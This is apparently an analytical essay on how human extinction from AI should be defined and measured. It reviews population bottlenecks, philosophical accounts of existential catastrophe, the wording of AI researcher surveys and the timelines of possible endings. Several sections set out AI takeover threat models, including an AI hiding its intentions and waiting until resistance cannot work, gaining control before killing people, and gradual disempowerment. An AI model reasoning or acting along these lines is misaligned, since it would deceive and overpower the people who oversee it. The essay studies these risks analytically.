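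Scattered groups would do much better if they could reach one another. People could marry outside their group, which slows inbreeding, and families from a healthy settlement could move into one that had failed. With enough contact, the fifty groups would have most of the genetic advantages of the town without its exposure to a single flood. (They would also catch one another's diseases.)

The weakest part of the example is its assumption that each group's survival is independent of the others'. A long worldwide winter would threaten all fifty groups at once, and so would an AI looking for them.

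### The evidence that small populations recover

In 2023 Wangjie Hu and colleagues used the genomes of living people to infer that our ancestors' population fell to about 1,280 breeding individuals some 930,000 years ago and stayed near that level for about 117,000 years. If they are right, a very small population survived for far longer than recorded history and eventually grew to eight billion people.

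Other geneticists dispute it. In 2025 Yun Deng, Rasmus Nielsen and Yun Song argued that the crash was probably a statistical artefact, and Trevor Cousins and Arun Durvasula found the evidence insufficient. An older study, *Divergence, demography and gene loss along the human lineage*, dated a fall in the ancestral population to a similar time, about 980,000 years ago. But it assumed that the effective size fell from 100,000 to 10,000 and estimated only when this happened, so it can't confirm a crash to 1,280.

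Even if the crash was real, it is weaker evidence than it seems that so few survivors could recover. The figure of 1,280 is an effective size, so the head count was probably several times larger and might have been above 5,000. Those ancestors also already knew how to live off the land around them, unlike most people who would survive the collapse of a modern city. And the genomes of people alive today can reveal such a crash only in a population that recovered. If ten other human populations had shrunk to the same size and died out, those genomes would show no trace of it.

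Animals offer similar evidence. *Bayesian Estimation of the Timing and Severity of a Population Bottleneck* (Chan, Anderson and Hadly, 2006) used ancient DNA from a burrowing rodent in Patagonia to estimate that its effective population fell from about 95,000 females to fewer than 300 nearly 3,000 years ago. The species then lasted at least 2,000 years with very little genetic diversity. This is good evidence that low diversity does not quickly drive a species extinct, though human babies need far more care than rodents do.

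Luisa Rodriguez, the interviewer mentioned above, examined in 2020 whether the collapse of modern civilization would lead fairly directly to human extinction. Her worst case was close to the 99.99% disaster described earlier, with about 800,000 survivors, ruined infrastructure and a disrupted climate. Even in that case, she thought extinction fairly unlikely.

Suppose 830,000 people survive in 830 groups of 1,000, and each group has a 99% chance of dying out. If the groups' fates are independent, the chance that they all die out is about one in 4,000. The survivors would also have the food, tools and books left by a much larger population, which would give them time to learn to farm.

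Rodriguez calls her work a first step, and she did not estimate the chance that a collapse would leave technology stagnant indefinitely. There is little other research to compare it with. 80,000 Hours' *Luisa Rodriguez on why global catastrophes seem unlikely to kill us all* points out that no university has a department for studying the aftermath of an apocalypse, and that governments have little incentive to plan for one. Rodriguez's conclusion also applies better to a disaster that ends than to an AI takeover that continues. Survivors of a war can start planting crops once it is over, but an AI that remained in control could stop survivors from planting or take their land.

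### Whether the threshold counts recoverable cases as extinction

The obvious objection to a threshold of 5,000 is that a few thousand people might rebuild the species, as Vermeer of RAND thinks they could. If 5,000 people grew in number by 1% a year, there would be more than eight billion people after about 1,440 years. Populations usually grew far more slowly before modern medicine, but small groups with enough land have sometimes grown faster than 1% a year. For example, in 1790 a party of 27 people, Polynesians and mutineers from the British ship *Bounty*, settled on Pitcairn Island in the Pacific. Within about ten years, violence, illness and accidents had left only one adult man alive, along with several women and many children. By 1856 the community had grown to 193 people, including a few newcomers and their families.

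A forecaster can reply that the threshold makes little difference in practice, because anything powerful enough to reduce eight billion people to 4,999 would probably kill the rest. That depends on the cause. A disease might never reach several thousand people on remote islands, and the tournament's definition would count this as extinction even if the species had a fair chance of recovering. An AI that was trying to kill everyone, or was taking over all the land people needed, would have no reason to stop at 4,999. For that kind of AI takeover, the chance of fewer than 5,000 survivors may be close to the chance of no survivors.

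But an AI might keep a few people alive on purpose. Suppose it maintained a reserve of 4,000 healthy people for ten thousand years, with good medical care and enough contact between families to avoid inbreeding. That population would be viable, and so not even functionally extinct. The tournament's definition would still count humanity as extinct, because it uses a fixed population threshold regardless of whether the survivors are viable, and 4,000 is below it.

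## The view that extinction is the wrong line to draw

The reserve of 4,000 people would keep the species alive, but many people would say that humanity had lost its future. An AI that kills eight billion people, almost everyone alive, but misses a few islands has not caused extinction either. Because of such cases, some philosophers think that extinction is the wrong line to draw. Some of them object that survival is not enough, and others that mass death is nearly as bad as extinction.

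### Existential catastrophe

Philosophers who think survival is not enough usually use the term "existential catastrophe". The standard definition, from a 2013 paper by Bostrom that Greaves quotes, covers both the premature extinction of intelligent life that began on Earth and the "permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable future development". In his 2020 book *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord shortens this to "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". His definition doesn't mention extinction separately because extinction would also destroy that potential.

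Bostrom's idea of humanity's potential is quite specific. He thinks humanity should reach "technological maturity", roughly the highest achievable level of productivity and control over nature. Cremer and Kemp (2021), in *Democratising Risk*, list the four ways in which he thinks this could fail:

- Humanity dies out before it reaches technological maturity.
- Humanity survives but never gets there, because civilisation collapses for good, keeps collapsing, or stagnates.
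- Humanity gets there in a way that is flawed beyond repair.
- Humanity gets there and then comes to ruin before it has made much use of it.

People could still be alive after a permanent collapse, or in a flawed but technologically mature world. Ord's shorter list consists of extinction, a collapse from which civilisation never recovers, and permanent dystopia.

Greaves argues that either extinction or existential catastrophe can occur without the other. Humanity will die out even if everything goes as well as possible, because the universe will eventually be unable to support life, and an end that late would not be a catastrophe in any sense that matters for decisions. It would also not necessarily be a catastrophe if successors with at least as much intelligence and capacity for well-being replaced *Homo sapiens* (which Torres calls terminal but not final extinction).

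Greaves describes three catastrophes that leave people alive. A nuclear war or pandemic might reduce humanity to a small population living at subsistence level that never rebuilds advanced civilisation. A totalitarian regime might use new technology to rule the whole world permanently, so that most future people have very bad lives. Extreme climate change might permanently cut the number of people the Earth can support.

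To cover these cases, she uses extinction as a yardstick. Let E be the expected value of the future as things stand, which is the value of each possible future multiplied by its probability and then added up. Let E(C) be the expected value if some event *C* happens, and E(X) the expected value if humanity goes extinct at once and painlessly. Then *C* is an existential catastrophe if

E − E(C) > α × (E − E(X)),

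where α is some large fraction. Greaves suggests that 90% would be a reasonable choice, and so would 50%.

One of her examples is a world dictatorship that has a 1% chance of ever falling. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a free future is worth 100, a future under the dictatorship is worth 5 and extinction is worth 0. If a free future was certain before the takeover, the expected value falls from 100 to 0.01 × 100 + 0.99 × 5, or about 6. The takeover loses about 94% of the value that extinction would lose, so it is an existential catastrophe even though everyone is alive and might one day be free. But if life under the dictatorship is worth 40, the loss is about 59%, and the takeover is an existential catastrophe if α is 50% but not if α is 90%.

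The small chance of escape also explains why Greaves prefers expected value to "potential". If humanity's potential means the best future still possible, the dictatorship hasn't reduced it at all.

Such a catastrophe might happen without people knowing. In another of her cases, a resistance movement hopes to overthrow a dictatorship. Advanced AI has made this impossible, but only the rulers' inner circle knows. Greaves thinks the catastrophe is the takeover itself. If the resistance discovers the truth fifty years later, its estimate of the future's value will collapse, but the discovery will only have revealed a loss that the takeover caused. She therefore interprets E(C) as the expected value given what *C* causes, excluding anything *C* is merely evidence for.

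In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne draw a more concrete line for AI, looking a few thousand years ahead. They count three outcomes as crossing it: extinction, a drastic reduction in population over thousands of years, and a loss of autonomy, in which AI systems are so dominant that people can no longer make meaningful choices. They do not count a loss of control, in which AI systems hold political power but leave people a good deal of freedom in their own lives, whether the systems seized that power or people gradually handed it over.

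The table applies these definitions to four futures in which people are alive, so none of them is literal extinction.

| What happens, permanently | Bostrom | Greaves | Cappelen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| A few hundred thousand people farm by hand | Catastrophe | Catastrophe | Catastrophe |
| AI systems keep people in misery and make every important choice for them | Catastrophe | Catastrophe | Catastrophe |
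| AI systems govern, but people choose their own work, partners and homes | Depends on whether this is a desirable future | Depends on how much worse it is than the alternatives | Not a catastrophe |
| Billions of people live well with little new technology | Catastrophe | Depends on how much better a high-technology future would be | Not a catastrophe |

The definitions agree about the miserable futures. They disagree about the tolerable ones, where the answer depends on what else humanity might have achieved.

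### Whether the last deaths matter most

The opposite objection usually starts from Parfit's comparison of peace, a war that kills 99% of people, and a war that kills everyone. Counting only deaths, the difference between peace and the 99% war (about 8.2 billion) is 99 times the difference between the two wars (83 million).

Parfit thought the gap between a war that kills 99% of people and one that kills everyone was larger than the gap between peace and the 99% war, because of everyone who would never be born. Bostrom conservatively estimates that humanity could have at least 10<sup>16</sup> more lives of normal length. That is over a million times the number of people who would die in the 99% war.

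This argument depends on the survivors recovering. Suppose that *F* people would live in the future if there were peace, and that the survivors of the 99% war have a probability *p* of bringing about the same future. Counting every life equally, present or future:

- Going from peace to the 99% war costs 8.2 billion lives plus (1 − *p*) × *F*.
- Going from the 99% war to extinction costs 83 million lives plus *p* × *F*.

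If *F* is enormous, the deaths in both lines hardly matter, and the step to extinction is the greater loss only if *p* is more than about one half. So someone who cares about the distant future as much as Parfit did should still consider the 99% war the bigger step if they expect the survivors to fail.

Parfit's ranking looks right for a war, on his own assumptions, because 83 million survivors would probably recover. But if an AI took over, left 83 million people alive and never let them rebuild, a follower of Parfit would agree with Bostrom and Ord that the catastrophe had already happened.

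Other philosophers reject the idea that unborn people make extinction special. Torres distinguishes Going Extinct, the process of dying out, from Being Extinct, the state of the world afterwards. Nearly everyone agrees that Going Extinct is bad if it involves suffering or early deaths. On what Torres calls equivalence views, extinction is bad only because of how it happens, since once everybody is dead, nobody is left to be harmed by humanity's absence. Extinction is then simply the largest possible death toll. On further-loss views, Being Extinct is also bad.

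The two are easiest to tell apart in a world where everybody freely chooses not to have children. The philosopher Jan Narveson, who holds an equivalence view, sees nothing bad in the choice even if it ends the species. Henry Sidgwick, a nineteenth-century utilitarian, thought one person's celibacy was harmless but a universal refusal to have children would be "the greatest of conceivable crimes".

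Further-loss views differ on what is lost besides the lives of those who die. A utilitarian who wants to maximize happiness will regret the happy people who never exist. Someone else may regret humanity's unfinished science, or that the only beings able to tell right from wrong may have disappeared from the universe. Torres pictures the badness of a catastrophe as a line on a graph that rises with the number of deaths. On an equivalence view, the line goes flat once everyone is dead. On a further-loss view, it jumps at that point, by anything from a few inches to several miles. Someone can therefore believe in a further loss without accepting Parfit's ranking, because they can be mildly sorry about the unfinished science and still think that 8.2 billion deaths are far worse.

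(There is also a third position, pro-extinctionism, on which it would be better if humanity no longer existed. Torres notes that most of its supporters still condemn killing people to bring this about.)

Both sides would call it an atrocity if an AI killed everyone within a week, but their disagreement affects which risks to reduce. Suppose a government can fund only one of two safety programmes. The first would remove a 2% chance that AI kills half of humanity, and the second would remove a 0.5% chance that AI kills everyone. On average, the first would prevent 83 million deaths and the second about 42 million. On an equivalence view the government should fund the first, but anyone who agrees with Parfit would choose the second.

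### How the public judges the last step

Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, tested Parfit's comparison on the public. They replaced his wars with an unspecified catastrophe and lowered the smaller death toll from 99% to 80% to make recovery more plausible. Participants ranked three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that immediately kills 80% of the world's population, and one that kills 100%. Those who ranked them in that order, from best to worst, then said whether the difference was greater between nobody and 80% dying or between 80% and everyone dying.

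Of 257 British participants who read this plain version, 213 gave the expected ranking. Only 50 of those 213 (23%) thought the step from 80% dying to everyone dying was the greater one. Parfit had predicted that most people would disagree with him.

Other participants read altered versions. In one, the victims were zebras. In another, the catastrophe left people unable to have children instead of killing them. A third was the plain version with a reminder to consider the long-term consequences, including the possibility of recovery. In the last, humanity would have a very long future without war, crime or depression unless everyone died. The table gives the share, among those with the expected ranking, who thought the step from 80% to 100% was greater.

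| Version | British public | US public | Oxford students | People whose main cause is reducing existential risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 23% | 19% | 37% | 86% |
| Zebras | 44% | 35% | not tested | not tested |
| Infertility instead of death | 47% | 29% | not tested | not tested |
| Reminder of the long term | 50% | 39% | not tested | not tested |
| Very good future | 77% | 67% | 77% | 95% |

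The final column comes from only 65 people. The rise for infertility in the US sample was also too small to be statistically significant.

Schubert and colleagues conclude that people concentrate on the victims and neglect the long-term consequences. The zebra and infertility results support this, at least in Britain, because people who had fewer human deaths to think about paid more attention to extinction itself. Participants who scored higher on a test of reflective thinking were more likely to judge the last step to be the greater one.

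But participants given the plain version weren't told whether the survivors would recover. Someone who thought the survivors probably wouldn't could choose the step from nobody dying to 80% dying and still care a great deal about the future, as the calculation above shows. The version with a very good future also makes people think about the long term and guarantees that humanity regains its original size after the 80% catastrophe, so the jump from 23% to 77% doesn't show how much people care about the quality of the future alone.

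More recent surveys suggest that many people believe in a further loss. *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026) found that between 66% and 70% of participants in the United States and China thought extinction within the next 100 years would be bad. Fewer than 10% thought it would be good, and the rest thought neither. The reasons they endorsed most strongly included the pain of those dying, but also the loss of all human progress and a duty to protect future generations. People can hold these views and still think the first several billion deaths are the larger part of the tragedy.

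### What surveys of AI researchers measure

Most participants in Coleman's surveys assumed that extinction would involve the death of every living human. The best-known survey of AI researchers defines the outcome more broadly, although news stories often report its results as the chance of extinction.

For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers in October 2023 who had recently published at leading AI venues. The survey contained three versions of a question about the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Each researcher saw one version, chosen at random, and the versions differed in the cause they named and in whether they set a time limit. The paper's 2024 preprint gives the wordings and most of the figures.

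| Cause named in the question | Time limit | Answers | Median | Mean | Share answering 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "future AI advances" | none | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" | none | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| "future AI advances" | "within the next 100 years" | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |

Because of the word "or", these figures cover both everyone dying and disempowerment with survivors. A researcher who thinks there is a 5% chance that everyone dies and no chance of disempowerment with survivors should answer 5%. So should one who puts those chances at 0.1% and 4.9%. Each answer is therefore only an upper limit on that person's estimate of the chance of extinction. From a median of 5%, we can infer only that the median for extinction alone would be between zero and 5%.

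The gap could be large. Greenblatt, for example, thinks about a quarter of AI takeovers would lead to literal extinction. A researcher who agreed with Greenblatt, put the chance of a takeover at 8% and regarded every takeover as permanent and severe disempowerment would answer 8% to the survey question, but would put the chance of extinction at 2%.

Katja Grace, who leads the survey, explains in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that she and her colleagues deliberately chose broad wording to include scenarios that are effectively the end of humanity even if some people are still alive. She accepts that nobody can tell how much of the probability is for literal extinction, but sees some evidence that the share is low, since several respondents mentioned other outcomes in their written comments. She also warns that summarising the results as a "risk of extinction" can mislead, particularly if the word makes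 readers think of different causes.

The wording also affects the answers in less logical ways. Losing control of AI systems is only one way AI advances could end or disempower humanity, so it cannot be more likely than all of the ways together. Yet the researchers who saw the narrower question gave a median twice as high. The 2022 survey had the same pattern, with medians of 5% for the broader question and 10% for the narrower one, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Perhaps mentioning loss of control brought a particular scenario to mind.

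Respondents also answered a more general question about the long-run effects of machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people. They gave a median probability of 5% and a mean of 9% to effects that were "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)", a category that included extinction only as an example.

Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that some critics object to the whole framing of the question and think that speculation about the future distracts from present harms such as discrimination. AI Impacts replies that the invitations did not mention risk, and that respondents who had thought little about the effects of very advanced AI gave the same median of 5%. This is a good answer to the suspicion that worried researchers dominated the sample, but it doesn't separate extinction from disempowerment.

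The results are also three years old. The group repeated the survey in 2024 but had not published those results by October 2025. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports on a newer survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping development of the most advanced AI. In 2023, about 35% preferred slower progress, although the question was different.

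Estimates that look comparable may therefore describe quite different events:

- *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) reports the survey's mean of 14.4% as "extinction risk", without mentioning disempowerment.
- Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, put the question from the first row of the table to 241 language models and got a median of 10%. "Existential risk" is a fair name for the outcome, though Kauk thinks the models were probably echoing what people have written.
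- *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) gives a mean of about 50% for an adapted version of the same question. The respondents had chosen to attend an event about the subject at Harvard.
- *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) sets a far lower bar, with more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses as examples of a catastrophic outcome. On that basis, 272 experts gave 18 of 24 AI risks more than a 10% chance of catastrophe within five years.
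- CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* reports an estimate from September 2026 that does concern everyone dying.

Headlines can also obscure the difference between extinction and other AI risks. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) quotes the AI researcher Paul Christiano on the risk of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control". Under the definition Cappelen and colleagues use, a loss of control might not even be an existential catastrophe.

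### Whether the broad concept depends on contested values

Cremer and Kemp argue that "existential catastrophe" looks like a technical term but depends on contested ethical views, which they trace to three beliefs: that people should aim to become something more than human, that the best world is the one with the most total well-being, and that effects on the very distant future can outweigh almost everything else. They think few people hold all three.

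Their best example is a society that lives fairly and sustainably for a billion years without major technological progress. Bostrom's definition counts this as an existential catastrophe, in the same category as a nuclear war that kills everyone next year, even though most people would presumably be delighted with such a future.

Ord's definition avoids naming a goal. He proposes that humanity should first make itself safe and then take time to decide what its potential is, in a "Long Reflection". Cremer and Kemp object that nobody can tell whether humanity's potential is safe without first deciding what that potential is. They also say the definition is too vague for a repeatable risk assessment, because it doesn't specify how much potential humanity has to lose or how certain the loss has to be. They think an openly stated value is easier to challenge than one hidden in a neutral word like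 "potential".

The choice of definition affects AI policy. Suppose the world permanently banned advanced AI, and this caused technology to stagnate. The ban would do no harm by a strict test of extinction, and might save everyone, but it could itself be the catastrophe by Bostrom's test. Cremer and Kemp point out that Ord considers AI the largest existential risk of the next hundred years, but recommends research into making it safe rather than stopping or delaying it. They suspect that the vision of a high-technology future has influenced this advice.

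They would therefore study the chance of human extinction separately from the question of which futures are worth having. This would also prevent journalists from making the common mistake of reporting Ord's one in six estimate for existential catastrophe as an estimate for extinction.

A strict count of deaths leaves out permanent subjugation. If we judged outcomes only by death toll, a world in which AI systems force everyone to work forever would be better than a train crash. Cremer and Kemp don't defend that conclusion, and they suggest researchers could start by listing dystopias that most ethical theories would reject.

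Permanent subjugation would surely be on such a list, even for someone who holds none of the three contested beliefs. A person who holds an equivalence view, and sees no loss in people never being born, can still object to what happens to each generation born into forced labour. Greaves similarly says that people who don't think early extinction would be enormously bad are still likely to regard a permanent totalitarian takeover as an existential catastrophe.

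So the criticism is a strong argument against counting technological stagnation as a catastrophe, but a much weaker one against counting subjugation. A forecaster could avoid most of the dispute by giving two probabilities, one that everyone dies and one that people survive but live permanently under AI control, and describing how those people would live. Readers who disagree about the value of unborn people or advanced technology could then use the same numbers.

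## Whether extinction has to be quick

None of the standard definitions of extinction requires it to be quick, although forecasters put deadlines on their questions. Humanity would be just as extinct if the last person died in 2150 as if everyone died on one afternoon in 2035. People who disagree about how fast AI would cause extinction often have different moments in mind.

### Three dates

Any extinction has a point after which nobody can prevent it, a date by which most people have died, and a date when the last person dies. For a large asteroid, all three might fall within a few years, but in other cases they can be much further apart.

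Ecologists use the term "extinction debt" for future extinctions that past events have already made likely. One example is a New Zealand shrub that relies on birds to pollinate it. Several of those bird species disappeared from part of the country in 1870, and the shrub has reproduced less ever since. It is still there because it grows slowly and lives a long time. A species can also survive long after its population collapses. When the land bridge at Panama rose from the sea 3 to 4.5 million years ago, it cut off nutrients to the Caribbean, and the populations of some tiny sea animals called bryozoans crashed. They took another one to two million years to die out.

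Newspapers have before now confused the date by which species are committed to extinction with the date they die out. Thomas, Cameron and Green (2004), in *Extinction risk from climate change*, estimated that moderate warming would leave 15–37% of species "committed to extinction" by 2050. Ganguli, in *Extinction linked to global warming*, quotes Chris Thomas explaining that some of these species would be extinct by then, but most would still be declining. Many news reports said that a million species would be extinct by 2050.

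Even calling a species "committed" to extinction can be too strong. After loggers broke up parts of the Amazon rainforest, bird species kept disappearing from the fragments for 12 years, but the losses slowed as forest grew back between them. An extinction debt describes the extinctions that will happen if conditions stay the same, so it marks a point of no return only if nobody can change those conditions.

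In *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over*, the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo argues that people who want to prevent a takeover should care most about the date when they lose the ability to change course, which might be years before an AI controls anything. In one of his examples, a developer has contained a very capable AI but doesn't know how to align it. Rivals will soon build their own, and there is no time to convince them of the danger. The rivals' AI might need years to conquer the world, but Kokotajlo thinks it would already be too late to stop it.

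Losing influence over the outcome doesn't guarantee doom, since the rivals' AI might turn out to be harmless. Kokotajlo accepts that the loss may be gradual. If the chance of preventing a takeover falls from 60% to 5% over ten years, any single date for the point of no return is somewhat arbitrary.

### Everyone at once

The best-known description of a quick extinction is in Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* (2022), an essay on the website of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which he co-founded. He wrote that losing a conflict with a sufficiently powerful AI would look at least as deadly as if everybody on Earth "suddenly falls over dead within the same second".

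Yudkowsky meant this scenario as a lower bound on how badly people would lose. He reasons that if a human can think of a plan to kill everyone without warning, a far more capable mind could find one that works at least as well, though it might look quite different. His argument is mainly about how one-sided the conflict would be, so a slower method that was just as certain to succeed would fit it equally well.

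He does have a reason to expect extinction to be sudden, though. People can respond to an attack they can see, so an AI that wanted to be sure of winning would hide its intentions until no response could work. It might wait even after it expected to win. If its chance of success were 99% today and 99.9% in a year, waiting would gain it 0.9 percentage points. Greenblatt, in his notes for Redwood Research, thinks an AI that waited that long would probably lose well under a billionth of the resources it could eventually reach in space. A patient AI would therefore wait, unless someone was about to build a rival to it.

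So even in the sudden version, only two of the three dates coincide. The point of no return comes before the deaths, perhaps by a week or perhaps by years, and nobody notices it.

AI Impacts replies that both sides can lose a conflict. An AI that killed everyone in a society like today's would probably doom itself too, because it would still depend on human labour. This is a good reason to doubt that an AI would choose to act so early, but a weaker answer to Yudkowsky's claim that people would lose.

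### Control first, deaths later

In its 2025 reply to RAND, the Existential Risk Observatory argues that conquerors usually take power by killing enough people to show that resistance is hopeless, not by killing everyone. It gives the example of the Netherlands, a country of 9 million people, which surrendered after German bombing killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam in May 1940. The group concludes that an AI could take control in a similar way and could then cause extinction by any means and over any timespan.

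The later history of the Netherlands partly supports this. The occupiers killed far more people after they gained control of the country than they had while conquering it. They began deporting Jews to the death camps in July 1942, more than two years after the surrender, and murdered roughly 100,000 of them.

But the occupation ended after five years, because Germany had not defeated Britain, the Soviet Union or the United States. A surrender isn't permanent if outsiders can reverse it, so an AI would need to control effectively the whole world. The figure of one in 8,000 is also a misleading guide to how many people an AI would have to kill to take control. The bombing came at the end of a five-day invasion by a much stronger army, and the Dutch surrendered partly because they expected more bombing.

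The argument does weaken RAND's case that people in remote places would survive, because an AI already in control would not have to find them quickly. If a hidden community had a 1% chance of being discovered each year, it would have a 37% chance of staying hidden for one century but only a 5% chance for three.

### A gradual loss of influence

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe a route to catastrophe with no attack, and with no AI that sets out to seize power. They start from the idea that economies, governments and cultures serve people fairly well largely because they need people. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of the US economy, and about 60% of the country's output goes to pay for labour. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. If AI can fill all these roles, that need disappears. The argument then runs roughly as follows:

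1. Companies give work to AI because it is cheaper. Then they give it decisions too, since a firm that waits for human approval loses business to one that doesn't.
2. People earn less, so they have less to spend, and companies have less reason to produce what people need.
3. Governments come to rely on taxes from AI profits. Like some oil-rich states, they can then afford to ignore their citizens, and automated police and soldiers won't refuse orders as human ones sometimes do.
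4. AI systems produce most news, entertainment and even companionship, which gives them a growing influence over what people believe and want.
5. Each change weakens the defences against the others. If people who lose their jobs turn to the state for support, for example, they become dependent on it just as it stops depending on them.

For a long time, this could look like prosperity. If the economy grew a hundredfold while people's share of all income fell from 100% to 2%, their total income would still double. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment, because people are well off but have less and less influence over the economy.

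But AI systems would also need land, energy and raw materials. If their demand made food ten times as expensive, the doubled income would buy only a fifth as much food as before. This would be absolute disempowerment, in which people struggle to meet basic needs in a very rich economy. Eventually, some necessities might not be for sale.

The last step, from disempowerment to extinction, is the weakest. Kulveit and colleagues argue that extinction is plausible because the loss of power would be global and permanent, and because human flourishing takes substantial resources, but bare survival takes far less. A few million people growing their own food would hardly affect an economy of that size, so the argument supports a prediction of poverty and mass death better than one of extinction. For everyone to die, AI-run industry would probably have to take over nearly all the land or make the planet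 unliveable.

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes a shorter version of the same chain, in which widespread use of AI leads people to lose their jobs and then be unable to afford to survive. It suggests that much of the remedy would come at the last step, by making sure people have what they need whether or not they work. Kulveit and colleagues would presumably answer that this works only while governments have a reason to keep paying.

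### Slow causes and a sudden collapse

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh contrasts two hypotheses. On the decisive hypothesis, the danger is an abrupt, large-scale event, such as a takeover by a superintelligent AI. On the accumulative hypothesis, many smaller disruptions gradually weaken society until some trigger causes an irreversible collapse.

She illustrates the accumulative hypothesis with a scenario set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, fabricated videos and propaganda have ruined public debate, and constant surveillance has worn away trust. Then an AI-driven cyberattack blacks out power grids on three continents. A healthier society might have recovered, but in this one markets crash, riots break out, AI systems in hospitals and communication networks fail, and regional conflicts grow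 into larger wars.

The causes build up over years in this scenario, but the collapse could take weeks. In a decisive takeover, power could change hands in a day, and people could then die out over a century. Knowing how fast the danger develops therefore doesn't help much in predicting how fast people would die.

Kasirzadeh quotes Ord's view that a true existential catastrophe must be "the decisive moment of human history" as an example of the belief that catastrophe is sudden, but a decisive moment can also be the start of a very slow extinction. In a passage that Kokotajlo quotes, Ord says we should focus on the time when people can still act, and he gives the delayed effects of climate change as an example.

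Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without humanity dying out. She replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, and that COVID-19 showed how quickly a local crisis can become global. This is a good reason to expect a collapse to spread, but it doesn't explain why people who grow their own food and have never relied on the power grid would die as well. Her scenario is more convincing as a route to the end of modern civilisation than to literal extinction.

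Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises both gradual accounts for including only feedback that makes matters worse. In these accounts, people lose their jobs and influence without mounting serious opposition, whereas in the past people have often fought over new technologies and changed how they developed. He thinks the expectation of very advanced AI could set off major social conflict before the technology arrives, which would make a smooth decline unlikely.

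Kulveit and colleagues consider resistance, but they think companies and countries that held back would lose out to those that didn't, and that governments could use AI to predict unrest and stop it early. Still, a slow process leaves more time to reverse it. If people had a 2% chance of doing so each year, the chance of fifty years passing without a reversal would be only 36%. The gradual route is most dangerous if that yearly chance shrinks as people lose influence, which Kulveit and colleagues expect.

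Falling births might be another slow route. Kulveit and colleagues mention the rise of AI romantic partners, and people who prefer them might have fewer children. But this is a guess, and birth rates were falling in most countries long before chatbots existed. Even if each generation were half the size of the last, with thirty years between them, a population of 8.3 billion would still be about 8 million after 300 years, and would take about a thousand years to fall to one person. Meanwhile, any group that kept having children would make up a growing share of the population. Falling births alone could end humanity within a lifetime or so only if almost everyone stopped having children at once, as in Torres's case of an AI that persuades them to.

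### Why estimates need a time limit

Humanity will eventually die out with or without AI, so the probability of extinction with no time limit is 100%. Anyone who estimates the risk from AI therefore has to specify a period, a cause or both. Greenblatt counts extinction only if it happens within 300 years of an AI takeover and because of it. Many forecasting questions stop at 2100. One version of the 2023 survey of AI researchers asked about the next 100 years.

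Suppose an AI takes permanent control in 2035 and the last person dies in 2150. Almost everyone might die in 2036, with 4,000 people surviving in a remote place, and that last person might be their last descendant. Or the AI might kill nobody but prevent all births after 2035, and the last person might die of old age at 115.

| What the estimate counts | Most people die in 2036 | No births after 2035 |
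|---|---|---|
| Nobody left alive, with no time limit | Included | Included |
| Everyone dead within 300 years of a takeover and because of it (Greenblatt) | Included | Included |
| Fewer than 5,000 people by 2100 (the forecasting tournament) | Included | Not included |
| Extinction by 2100, or a population that falls below one million by then and stays there (Rosenberg and colleagues) | Included | Not included |
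| Extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment by 2123 (the survey of AI researchers) | Included, as disempowerment | Included, as disempowerment |

If nobody was born after 2035, more than a billion people could still be alive in 2100, all of them about 65 or older. A forecaster who foresaw this would have to say that AI won't cause extinction by 2100, even though the point of no return was in 2035. If the last person died in 2350 instead, extinction would fall outside Greenblatt's limit too.

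Deadlines may explain part of the disagreement between people who are worried about AI and people who aren't. In Rosenberg and colleagues' project, the median probability given for existential catastrophe by 2100 was 0.12% among the sceptics and 20% among the concerned participants. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports that the same groups were much closer over the next thousand years, with the sceptics at a median of 30% and the concerned group at 40% for a severe outcome caused by AI. These outcomes also included a halving of the population and very low well-being, so the longer period can't account for all of the change. But the sceptics did expect far slower change. Their median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2450, compared with 2045 for the concerned group.

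### When an ending stops being AI's doing

The longer the delay, the harder it is to say what caused the extinction. Suppose an AI takes over in 2035 and leaves a few million people alone until a natural disease kills them all in 2300. This is within Greenblatt's 300 years, but the takeover isn't obviously the cause. The AI seems responsible if it had closed the laboratories that would have produced a vaccine, but not if the disease would have killed everyone anyway.

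Whether an AI caused an extinction depends more on what happens during the delay than on how long the delay lasts. The New Zealand shrub is still in trouble because of birds that vanished more than 150 years ago, and that explanation is as good now as it was then. Similarly, if an AI prevents all births and the last person dies in 2150, it has caused the extinction as much as if it had killed everyone in 2036. An unrelated disaster could break the causal link after ten years, but the link could also last five hundred.

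Time is still a rough guide, because the chance of an unrelated disaster grows over time. If humanity had a 1% chance per century of dying out from something other than AI (an invented figure), the chance would be about 3% over 300 years and 63% over 10,000. So if humanity died out 300 years after a takeover, we could be fairly confident that it would otherwise have survived that long. If it died out after 10,000 years, it would probably have done so by then without a takeover.

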